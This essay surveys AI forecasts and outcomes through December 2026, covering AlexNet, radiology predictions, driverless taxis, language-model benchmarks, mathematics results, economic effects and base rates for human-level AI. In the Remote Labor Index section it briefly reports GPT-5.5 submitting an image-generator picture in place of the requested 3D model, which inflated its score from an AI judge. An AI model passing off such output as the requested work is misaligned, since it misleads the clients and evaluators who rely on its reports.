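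Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest with a neural network whose five guesses per image missed the correct label 15.3% of the time. The runner-up, which used older methods, missed it 26.2% of the time, about the same as the previous year's winner.

The Toronto network had eight layers and about 60 million adjustable weights. Its first five layers applied small filters across the whole image, using the same weights everywhere. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel's brightness from that of its right-hand neighbour turns a row of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 9, 9 into 0, 0, 9, 0, so it responds where dark meets light. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, so does the response. Rosenblatt's Mark I had to learn a square on the left and a square on the right separately, a problem that shared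 filters largely remove.

AlexNet learned its filters through backpropagation from 1.2 million labelled photographs, instead of using filters designed by people. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The first layer learned to detect edges and colours, and later layers combined these into textures and parts of objects.

The main ideas were old. Backpropagation had been well known since 1986, and LeCun's digit readers had shared filters in the same way. The Toronto group had far more data and computing power, which suggested that other researchers could improve on its results by adding still more of both, without a new theory of vision. By 2015 a Microsoft network had cut the error rate to 3.6%. A researcher who practised and then took the test got 5.1% wrong, but the test required telling many breeds of dog apart, which makes it an odd measure of human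 sight.

Google hired the three Toronto researchers in 2013 and used a similar network that year to let people search their own photographs by typing a word such as "beach". People still do this more than ten years later. Neural speech recognition on phones has also lasted at least ten years, and neural translation reached ten years this autumn.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

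Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals are still training radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training posts in 2025, 4% more than the year before. She also cited a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work that a scan-reading program does not do, such as talking to patients and other doctors. MYCIN's builders had also found that diagnosis was only part of a doctor's work.

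The best evidence on what AI can do for radiology comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, a program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

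| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had no more false alarms than the control group, and interim results showed that radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The difference in cancers between screenings could be due to chance, so this large randomised trial shows that AI support was at least as safe as the usual method and found more cancers at screening. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test whether AI could replace radiologists, even just for reading mammograms.

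Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The trial supports him on the direction, but his advice to stop training radiologists was still bad. American doctors train for about five years after medical school to become radiologists, so if hospitals had stopped accepting trainees in 2017, no new radiologists would have finished training from 2022.

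### Driverless cars by 2020

The makers of driverless cars gave firmer dates:

| Who and when | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to experience driverless cars | 2017 | Late: a public service opened in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels, in high volume, for ride services | 2021 | Missed: Ford gave up in 2022 |
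| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |

Waymo, which began as a Google project, reported in February 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, with nobody in the driver's seat. It gave about 15 million rides in 2025. A safety recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 of its cars, which suggests a fleet about 0.3% of the size Musk had promised for 2020. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat.

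Ordinary driving proved easier to automate than handling unusual events, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Each kind of event is rare, but there are so many kinds that cars meet them often. Waymo deals with these partly by limiting where its cars go. It also makes detailed maps of each area, fits the cars with laser sensors as well as cameras, and has staff who can remotely advise cars when their software can't work out what to do. Deep learning made the service possible, but Waymo needed a lot of other engineering to make it safe enough to open.

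### Dates for human-level AI

In July 2020 Musk told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. That deadline passed in 2025. By 2024, according to *Communications of the ACM*, Musk expected such AI within another year or two, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expected it in four or five. Musk's second deadline is about to pass. Altman's falls in 2028 or 2029, so it is too early to judge his prediction.

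In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that machines would overtake human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, a forecast that is also still open. It has lasted longer than Musk's mainly because it allowed a 25-year window.

### One model for many jobs

Every widely used system in the earlier sections did one kind of work. R1 configured computers, and Deep Blue played chess. A large language model does many kinds of work that nobody specifically programmed it to do, and hardly anyone in 2012 had promised that.

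A language model's breadth comes from its training. It learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, and good predictions depend on many different abilities. Knowing geography helps it continue "The capital of Peru is", being able to add helps with "17 + 26 =", and following the plot helps it name the murderer on the last page of a detective story. Developers then train the model further on examples of helpful answers and on problems with known solutions, and give it tools such as a web browser.

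Early versions of ChatGPT were unreliable. When it appeared in November 2022, it invented facts freely, and a lawyer who trusted it filed a brief citing cases that did not exist. In Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh described testing it on the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about whether to switch doors on a game show. It explained the standard version correctly. He then changed a word or two to make six versions in which switching would not help. It still recommended switching every time, and he concluded that it was faking its reasoning.

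That was a fair criticism of the chatbots of the time, but it no longer describes the best models. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that their weaknesses are now less about simple errors or invented facts and are harder to describe. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can fill in online forms, update customer records, analyse scientific data, build a website and test software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

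### Mathematics in 2026

AI's progress in mathematics surprised even people who worked on it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes six months of results:

- On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It was the first fairly famous problem that a language model had resolved.
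- In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for the flow of fluids. It is one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a prize of $1 million.
- In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706 significant ones, and *Quanta Magazine* counts 377.
- On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude.

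The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It is the claim that a certain function equals zero only at some easily located points and at points along a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many numbers below a trillion are prime, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million, out of about 37.6 billion primes. Mathematicians had already counted the primes that far, but the same kind of guarantee now holds for numbers much too large to check by counting.

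Alpöge published the proof only as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled and proved exactly the statement that experts had already vetted. Several independently written checkers then accepted every step. So the proof is correct, but mathematicians don't yet understand it. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

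These results came much sooner than experts had expected. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt each, whereas Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude for months on the Riemann proof. That proof is therefore better evidence of what a specialist and an AI can do together than of what an AI can do alone.

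It is also uncertain how well success in mathematics predicts success in other work. Tao had explained in March that mathematicians prize such problems because solving them probably requires a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection. If he is right, the proof is hard to dismiss as a recombination of known tricks. But a computer can check proofs automatically, which gives an AI a clear signal of whether each attempt succeeded. Williams points out that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

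### What the Remote Labor Index measures

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on paid work that computers cannot check automatically. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects for it, most of them from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, architectural plans, product designs, games and data analysis. They took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. The averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

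An AI agent receives the client's brief and the same files the freelancer had. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with one another about 94% of the time.

| When | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
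| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first score amounts to six projects out of 240 and the last to 99. The six were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 together, or 1.2% of the total value of the work. Agents in 2025 often failed in ways that clients wouldn't accept from a freelancer. About 18% of their submissions contained corrupted files, and another kind of failure was a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

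Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the latest score, along with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The previous record was 21.3%, set by Anthropic's Opus 5.5, so the best score almost doubled in one step. By contrast, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's abilities mostly improved continuously and broadly, with few sudden jumps. The study used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks.

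The two findings can both be right, because a client rejects a project if any important part of it is bad. Suppose a project has ten parts, and that success on one part doesn't affect the others. If the agent does each part acceptably 69% of the time, the project passes 0.69¹⁰ = 2.4% of the time. At 91.5%, it passes 41% of the time. Raising the success rate on each part by a third therefore produces almost seventeen times as many acceptable projects.

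Some of the rise also comes from better equipment around the models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that by mid-2026 testers were giving each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. They let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, not much less than the $200 the median freelancer charged. A buyer would care only about the result, but the figures from 2025 and 2026 don't measure the improvement in the models alone.

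The evaluators have to be human. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which ranked the models in roughly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times its true score. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to show a crude 3D model but came from an image generator, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file.

Projects that took people longer were not harder for AI, so it is hard to predict from a project's length whether an AI can do it. The models of mid-2026 still could not do some quick projects, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones, such as digital art, in minutes.

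The index leaves out physical work and work that involves talking to a client or belonging to a team. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the index's projects are so self-contained that even a high score would not mean AI could take over whole professions. Epoch AI, the research group that employs Brand and Burnham, tried a test closer to a real job by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The best two averaged 65% on Epoch's marking scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November 2026, Hong tested newer models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

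### From better tools to a bigger economy

A model can be very capable without changing the economy much. The clearest evidence comes from programming, where people adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) adds that downloads did not rise to match.

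A calculation shows how this can happen. An increase of 180% means that programmers write code 2.8 times as fast. Suppose that a release used to take 100 hours of work, 36 of them spent writing code, and that everything else, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing, takes as long as before. The total falls to 64 + 36 ÷ 2.8 = 77 hours, so the same team can publish 30% more releases. Further gains in coding speed would help less and less, and even if coding took no time, the team could publish only 56% more releases than before. That limit would rise if AI also took over the reviewing and testing.

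People have adopted AI very quickly. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, compared with 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by October. No earlier AI paradigm reached nearly as many people, at least under its own name.

The effect on employment is much harder to see. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America. In Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers typically lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would have on its earlier trend.

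Layoff counts may miss AI's effect on jobs. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, mostly because employers hired fewer people. They name AI as a possible cause. But white-collar hiring had boomed just after the pandemic and interest rates then rose sharply, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to AI.

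### The verdict in December 2026

Deep learning's sponsors are mostly technology companies and their investors, who want systems that can do many kinds of paid work. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce.

| Level of goal | Target | Date | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Recognise objects in photographs | None given | Met, with durable use |
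| Product | Driverless taxis open to the public | Three years late | Met in some cities |
| Product | A million robotaxis | Missed | Open |
| Product | Do better than radiologists | Missed | Open, though AI already helps in breast screening |
| Sponsor | Agents that change what companies produce | Missed for most work | Met in programming, open elsewhere |
| Human-level AI | Nearly all human intellectual work | Musk's 2020 date missed, Altman's not yet due | Open |

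The sponsor's row is the hardest to judge. At the end of 2025 the best agents could finish about 2.5% of freelance projects, so Altman's prediction was too early for most kinds of work. A year later they could finish 40%. If that improvement continues, he will have been wrong by a year or two, a small error for this field.

Whether AI has reached human level depends partly on the definition. Mollick asks whether AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and answers "almost". OpenAI's 2018 charter has a stricter definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fable 5.2 fails on more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which counts a tie with the freelancer as a success and leaves out much of the work people are paid for. It does not meet OpenAI's definition, or the even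 stricter definition of human-level AI as the ability to do nearly all intellectual work.

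## What the cases share and where they differ

Deep learning is where most earlier approaches were a decade or two after they began. People rely on some of its products, but it has not yet met the largest goals set for it. The table compares it with the other cases, with separate rows for the Fifth Generation project, Cyc, speech recognition and translation.

| Case | Widest stated goal | Narrowest dated goal and result | Durable use | Bottleneck | Widest goal by December 2026 |
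|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Recognise people, translate speech | Working model within a year: at most several months late | Adaptive filters, from the related Adaline | No way to train hidden layers | Reached by deep learning |
| General problem solving | Any work a person can do, by 1980 | World chess champion by 1967: reached in 1997 | Lisp, route finding, constraint solvers, proof checkers | Combinatorial explosion | Not reached |
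| Expert systems | Diagnose better than any doctor | Configure 75% of DEC's orders by September 1979: met | Business-rule engines | Getting rules from experts and keeping them right | Open; deep learning has come closest |
| Fifth Generation | Computers that reason from large stores of knowledge | 100 million inferences a second within ten years: met | Little directly | Missing rules; ordinary processors caught up | Largely reached by language models |
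| Cyc | Know all that humanity knows, by 2011 | Learn mainly by reading from about 1995: missed | Hard to verify | Entering knowledge by hand | Language models learn by reading; the rest is open |
| Speech recognition | 10,000 words spoken by anyone | 1,000 words in a quiet room by 1976: met | Dictation, telephone services, phone assistants | Scarce text and slow computers, then models too simple for conversation | Reached by statistical methods for clear speech in major languages |
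| Machine translation | Scientific text with no human editing | Several languages in important fields by 1959: missed | Web translation | Hand-written rules, then too little context | Reached by neural networks for major languages |
| Bayesian networks | Intelligence itself, as Pearl later recalled | None | Player rankings, forensic identification | People had to choose the variables | Not reached |
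| Deep learning | AI vastly smarter than people, by 2025 | Driverless rides for the public by 2017: reached in 2020 | Photo search, speech recognition, translation | Not yet known | Open |

Builders met three of the narrow goals on time, those for R1, the Fifth Generation machines and speech recognition. All three were figures they had committed to in a plan or an agreement with their funders. The goals missed by years came from speeches, press events and other public forecasts. A negotiated target may also be easier to hit because both sides want to be able to declare success. Roberts's advisers, for example, had talked him down from 10,000 words to 1,000.

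### Demonstrations and real conditions

One explanation for the shortfalls is that builders demonstrated their systems on tasks easier than the real job. A famous example is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for a 1971 thesis. It took typed English commands about a simulated table of coloured blocks. It could work out, for instance, whether any block was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than whatever it stood on. Textbooks reprinted its conversation with Winograd for decades. According to Communications of the ACM, Winograd later said that the dialogue was carefully scripted and that the program was never reliable, even with blocks.

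Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for treating every such success as progress towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell describes two reasons people make this mistake. They don't notice how much work their own brains do when they see or hold a conversation, so they overrate a machine that can do something they find hard, such as chess. Researchers also give their programs flattering names. Drew McDermott suggested in 1976 that anyone who had called a routine "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince people that it understood anything.

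Easy demonstrations explain the high expectations well, but they are a poor guide to which systems lasted. R1 stayed in use despite having trouble in real factories, while MYCIN was never used on a hospital ward even though it did well on real cases.

### What people had to supply

A second explanation, from Dhar, is that each approach depended on something people had to provide by hand, and they could not provide enough of it. He ranks paradigms by how much people must prepare the input, from "high" for expert systems to "minimal" for language models.

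This explanation fits expert systems, Cyc, Bayesian networks and the early translation programs very well. It fits general problem solving fairly well, because people had to find the heuristics and choose how to describe each problem. But it doesn't fit the perceptron, which learned from examples and lacked a training method for more layers. It also doesn't explain why statistical speech recognition slowed down in the 2000s, since that method already got its probabilities from data.

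*The Mathematics of AI Winters* has a broader list of obstacles, covering what a paradigm's models can represent, how much computation they need, and how much data they need before anyone can trust the results. It considers a paradigm fragile when at least two of these three limits apply at once under realistic budgets. The perceptron had trouble with the first two. Even the best single-layer unit gets one of the four exclusive-or inputs wrong, and a hidden layer fixes that only if someone can find the weights. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that even with two hidden threshold units, deciding whether suitable weights exist is NP-complete.

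That theorem describes the worst case. It still holds, but engineers now train networks with billions of weights, so a proof that a problem can be hard is weak evidence that a paradigm will stall on it. The list also leaves out the difficulty of getting specialists to state their knowledge as rules, which hurt expert systems more than any theorem did.

### Funding and promises

Early AI researchers had good reasons to exaggerate. They needed expensive computers, had few products to sell and depended on a handful of sponsors. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or a commitment to deliver anything specific. According to Communications of the ACM, the field's health therefore depended on persuading sponsors that spectacular success was "just around the corner". Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's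 AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

But big promises and generous sponsors do not always lead to disappointment. Forecasts for graphics and databases were also too optimistic, yet the historian Thomas Haigh points out that those fields eventually surpassed them. ARPA supported graphics and the network that became the internet as informally as it supported AI. The pressure to impress sponsors can therefore explain why AI researchers promised so much, but not why they delivered less than researchers in these other fields.

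Haigh's comparison of expert systems with relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables, suggests that expert systems were held back by the skill and labor they required from their buyers. Both started as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, and both led to impressive prototypes, Turing Awards and startups with close ties to universities. Database companies such as Oracle thrived, while most buyers of expert-system software could not build up the skills to use it. Expert systems also needed more upkeep. A company's ordinary business fills its database with records, but someone has to keep writing an expert system's rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems.

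### Goals too wide to meet

Success can also be partial because people phrased the goal so broadly. A machine that did nine-tenths of all human work would be the most important invention in history, but it would still fall short of Simon's "any work that a man can do". The historian Jon Agar, whom Haigh cites, says that blurred categories let AI researchers turn narrow achievements into vast promises. The blurring also left the researchers open to critics like Lighthill, who asked what a particular program had to do with general intelligence.

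Speech recognition supports this explanation. Even its widest goal specified a vocabulary size, and statistical methods eventually reached it. Translation also had a testable goal, but hand-written rules never came close to meeting it. So wide goals make the record look more uniform than it is, but some methods did fail at the jobs their builders had chosen.

### Differences that matter for prediction

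For a forecaster, the differences are probably more useful than the similarities. The most important difference is whether a method improves with more computing power, even without new ideas. Statistical speech recognition and chess programs improved this way, although better algorithms helped too, and deep learning clearly does as well. Faster computers did much less for expert systems, Cyc and the general problem solvers.

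The second difference is whether skill at one task carries over to another. Each new system built with EMYCIN needed its own rules. Dhar notes that a machine-learning system trained to predict pneumonia in one hospital might not work in a nearby one. In 2021 Mitchell wrote that deep learning systems often failed to apply what they had learned to new situations. Language models have since become much better at this. That makes the reasoning behind the first-step fallacy more defensible, because when one model does many jobs, an improvement at one of them is some evidence about the others.

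The evidence about deep learning is still uneven. Econlib, an economics website, describes a January 2026 model by the economist Joshua Gans in which larger AI systems are better on average but still fail unexpectedly on tasks close to ones they do well. Users see a general benchmark score, but they need to know whether the system will get their own task right.

The source of funding also matters. A single critical report could end most American funding for machine translation because so few agencies were paying for it. Companies now provide most of the money, and there is far more of it. Senator puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024. Prices roughly tripled over that period, so the real increase was more than eightyfold, though the two figures don't cover quite the same things.

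More money does not make a slump less likely. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models a market in which demand depends more on hype and reputation than on stable needs, and finds that each boom and bust is generally larger than the one before. The paper accepts that earlier winters also had intellectual causes. Funding cuts can also affect research years later. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) summarises an argument by the computer scientist James Hendler that American cuts in the 1970s helped to cause the winter of the late 1980s. If Hendler is right, forecasters who watch only current budgets will be late to notice a coming winter.

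Finally, systems did better when people needed them before anyone made promises about them. DEC and the telephone companies already had the problems that R1 and the adaptive filter solved, whereas MYCIN's builders and ICOT looked for users afterwards. Brooks (1988) describes a similar problem with factory robots in *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine. Startups had promised a revolution based on demonstrations that ignored cost and the rest of the factory. The robots were useful, but less so than the startups had predicted in their business plans.

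Deep learning has examples of promises made both before and after a product had users. Tesla promised a million robotaxis before it had carried any robotaxi passengers, but more than 100 million people were already using ChatGPT when Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce.

### Which cases people remember

The table contains approaches that people still talk about, and they are not a fair sample of everything AI researchers tried or said.

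Bold forecasts are easier to remember than cautious ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that researchers in the 1972 survey gave more pessimistic forecasts than the six early public statements in a well-known collection. Muehlhauser warns that the collection may be badly skewed. About 70% of its 65 forecasts come from three groups of people, and the institute behind the search for forecasts had ties to two of them. Most early papers on AI gave no timetable at all, and sceptics may have seen less reason to publish one.

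People can also exaggerate failed forecasts when they retell them. In the 1988 column, Brooks wrote that a Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that neural networks would make programming obsolete by 1963, because people would talk to them in English. In 2025, Brooks reread the original, a paper by Bernard Widrow. In the paper, Widrow hoped to build a computer that people would teach "with the language of men" and planned a machine with 1,500 weights for the following year, but he did not say that programming would be obsolete by 1963. Brooks admitted that he had overstated the claim but still thought Widrow had been far too optimistic, since today's language models need more than a billion times as many weights.

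Successes, on the other hand, tend to lose the name "AI". People usually credit John McCarthy with the saying in the title of O'Toole's *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore* (2024), but O'Toole found no attribution to him before October 2011. The idea is much older. In 1971 Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael, one of Shakey's builders, with defining AI as the problems that "we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer". Pamela McCorduck wrote that practical successes became "silent partners" in other fields and left AI researchers with "the tough nuts that couldn't yet be cracked" (quoted in Smart People I Know, *What is the AI effect and why should you care?*, 2023).

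Several rows of the table show this. Programs that solve calculus problems became part of the study of algorithms. In the 1990s companies started to call expert-system rules "business logic". IBM never thought of its speech recognition as AI, and many people who worked on neural networks called their field pattern recognition or machine learning. Someone who counted only products sold as AI in 2005 would have missed most of the lasting uses.

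Histories also leave out whole approaches. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) examined 16 published charts of AI's ups and downs. None mentioned the Semantic Web, a 2001 plan to label information on web pages so that software agents could understand it and act for their users. The charts typically show those years as a winter. The main classification of computing research doesn't list the Semantic Web under AI either, although it relied on logic and knowledge representation, both central to symbolic AI.

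Software agents had already been through one round of hype. In 1996 the researcher Hyacinth Nwana wrote that any information-based organisation that did not invest in them "may be committing commercial hara-kiri". Three years later Nwana and a colleague conceded that expectations had been too high. Artificial life, which studied programs that copied themselves and evolved, caused much excitement in the early 1990s and then faded as a discipline, according to Communications of the ACM. But in the same years Brooks led a robotics movement that replaced detailed planning with quick reactions to the surroundings, which resulted in millions of robot vacuum cleaners.

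These biases distort AI's record in different directions. Famous bad forecasts and successes that were later renamed make it look worse than it was, while forgotten approaches probably make it look better, because an approach that left little behind is easier to forget. There is also a national bias, since most histories in English cover mainly the United States and Britain. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily during the period those histories call the AI winter.

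### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known attempt to find a rule in this history is a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods able to use more computing power win in the end, and by a large margin. He describes a sequence that he thinks has happened repeatedly:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
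2. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying.
3. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way.
4. Someone eventually makes a breakthrough with the opposite approach, using large amounts of computation for search or learning.

In his view, researchers keep making the mistake because they plan for the computers they have. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows less than threefold during a three-year project but about a thousandfold in 20 years. Using knowledge cleverly can easily help more than a threefold gain in computing power, but it rarely helps more than a thousandfold gain.

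Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Translation and common sense, where language models overtook Cyc, fit his argument just as well. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, impressed by computers that could do 500 multiplications a second, imagined machines that would take dictation and translate. Such machines now exist, but according to Brooks they run on hardware about 100 billion times as fast and also took more than 50 years of research.

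General problem solving fits the lesson badly. The general problem solvers relied on search, one of the two methods that Sutton says "seem to scale arbitrarily", but they still ran into the combinatorial explosion. Search succeeded in chess and Go only when programs could also judge positions well, and Deep Blue's designers built much of that ability in by hand.

The perceptron also fits Sutton's lesson poorly. It was a general learning method that used hardly any human knowledge, but making it larger would not have made it succeed. The Fifth Generation project relied directly on more computation and still produced little that people used. Sutton could correctly answer that none of these methods could make good use of more computing power, but that was much harder to tell in advance. If we decide which methods scale only after seeing which ones succeeded, no result could contradict the lesson,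 and forecasters can't use it.

Hand-written rules have also remained in use in business-rule engines and proof checkers, where nobody would want the software to learn different rules from data.

Even where computation matters, better ideas can matter as much. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) studied programs that decide whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true together, a problem that comes up in checking chip designs. It compared modern programs running on 20-year-old computers with 20-year-old programs running on modern computers. Two decades of better algorithms had at least as much impact as two decades of better hardware.

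This is evidence against the slogan "scale is all you need", a cruder version of Sutton's argument. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) traces the slogan to readings of his essay and rejects it. Sutton wrote that researchers should build in methods for discovering things instead of what people have already discovered, which leaves room for better algorithms. He also noted that modern vision networks keep a few built-in assumptions, such as shared filters. His argument also doesn't imply that the most successful system will be a general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) agrees with Sutton that hand-built knowledge is losing its value, but argues that systems should still specialise. A general method can produce a narrow system, as AlphaZero's learning method did with chess.

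Sutton's "bitter lesson" holds up best as advice for choosing between two methods for the same task, when data is plentiful or a program can practise and check whether it succeeded. It is little help in predicting how long the better method will take to win, and it does not guarantee that method will stay ahead. Statistical translation beat hand-written rules, as Sutton would have expected, and then lost to neural networks.

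## How much a forecaster can learn from so few cases

To use this record, a forecaster has to turn it into a base rate, the share of past attempts that succeeded. The eight cases before deep learning make four paradigms if the symbolic projects count as one and statistical speech and translation as another: perceptrons, symbolic AI, statistical methods and Bayesian networks. None of them produced human-level AI. That makes the base rate zero, but four failures are far too few to show that deep learning has no chance of producing it.

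### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. After three sunrises, certainty would be premature. Laplace's rule of succession is:

chance of success next time = (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no successes among the four paradigms, it gives (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 1 in 6. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, adds half a success and half a failure, which gives 0.5 ÷ 5, or 1 in 10. It suits someone who suspects that most things of this kind are either almost sure to happen or almost sure not to. The history of AI gives no strong reason to prefer one rule to the other, even though Laplace's estimate is two-thirds higher.

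The real observations don't narrow the range of plausible answers much either. If each paradigm had a one-in-three chance of succeeding, four in a row would still fail about a fifth of the time.

The choice of reference class matters even more than the choice of rule:

| What counts as an attempt | Successes | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four paradigms, aiming at human-level AI | 0 of 4 | 17% | 10% |
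| All eight cases separately | 0 of 8 | 10% | 6% |
| Only general problem solving and Cyc | 0 of 2 | 25% | 17% |
| Chess, speech, translation and reading digits, by any method | 4 of 4 | 83% | 90% |
| The same four goals, by the first method researchers backed | 1 of 4 | 33% | 30% |

Each row is defensible. IBM's speech group never set out to build human-level AI, so it seems unfair to count its work as a failed attempt. But dropping everyone who had a narrower aim leaves very few cases. In the last row, only chess counts as a success, because Deep Blue used the kind of search that Herbert Simon had in mind. The networks that learned to read digits descended from the perceptron, though, and someone who treats them as the same method gets two successes out of four, which gives a 50% chance under either rule.

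Another difference is that counting by goal estimates whether AI researchers will eventually reach a goal by some method, while counting by paradigm estimates whether deep learning will be that method. Someone could believe, without contradiction, that human-level AI is very likely in the end and that deep learning probably won't produce it.

The high figures for goals should be much lower, though. Chess and digit recognition are on the list because computers mastered them, and all four goals are much narrower than human-level AI. If the list also included four unmet goals, Laplace's rule would give 50%.

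Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, observe that forecasters who reason from past cases rarely justify grouping those cases together. The paper suggests imagining that history had gone slightly differently and checking whether the pattern would survive. The count of four paradigms does badly on this test. If Bernard Widrow's group had worked out how to train hidden layers in the 1960s, historians might now treat the perceptron as the start of one long neural-network paradigm that is still under way, instead of counting it as a separate failure.

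### Counting years instead

Another approach treats each year of research as an attempt to build human-level AI. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's 2021 study for the funder Open Philanthropy, starts with the 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the following year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

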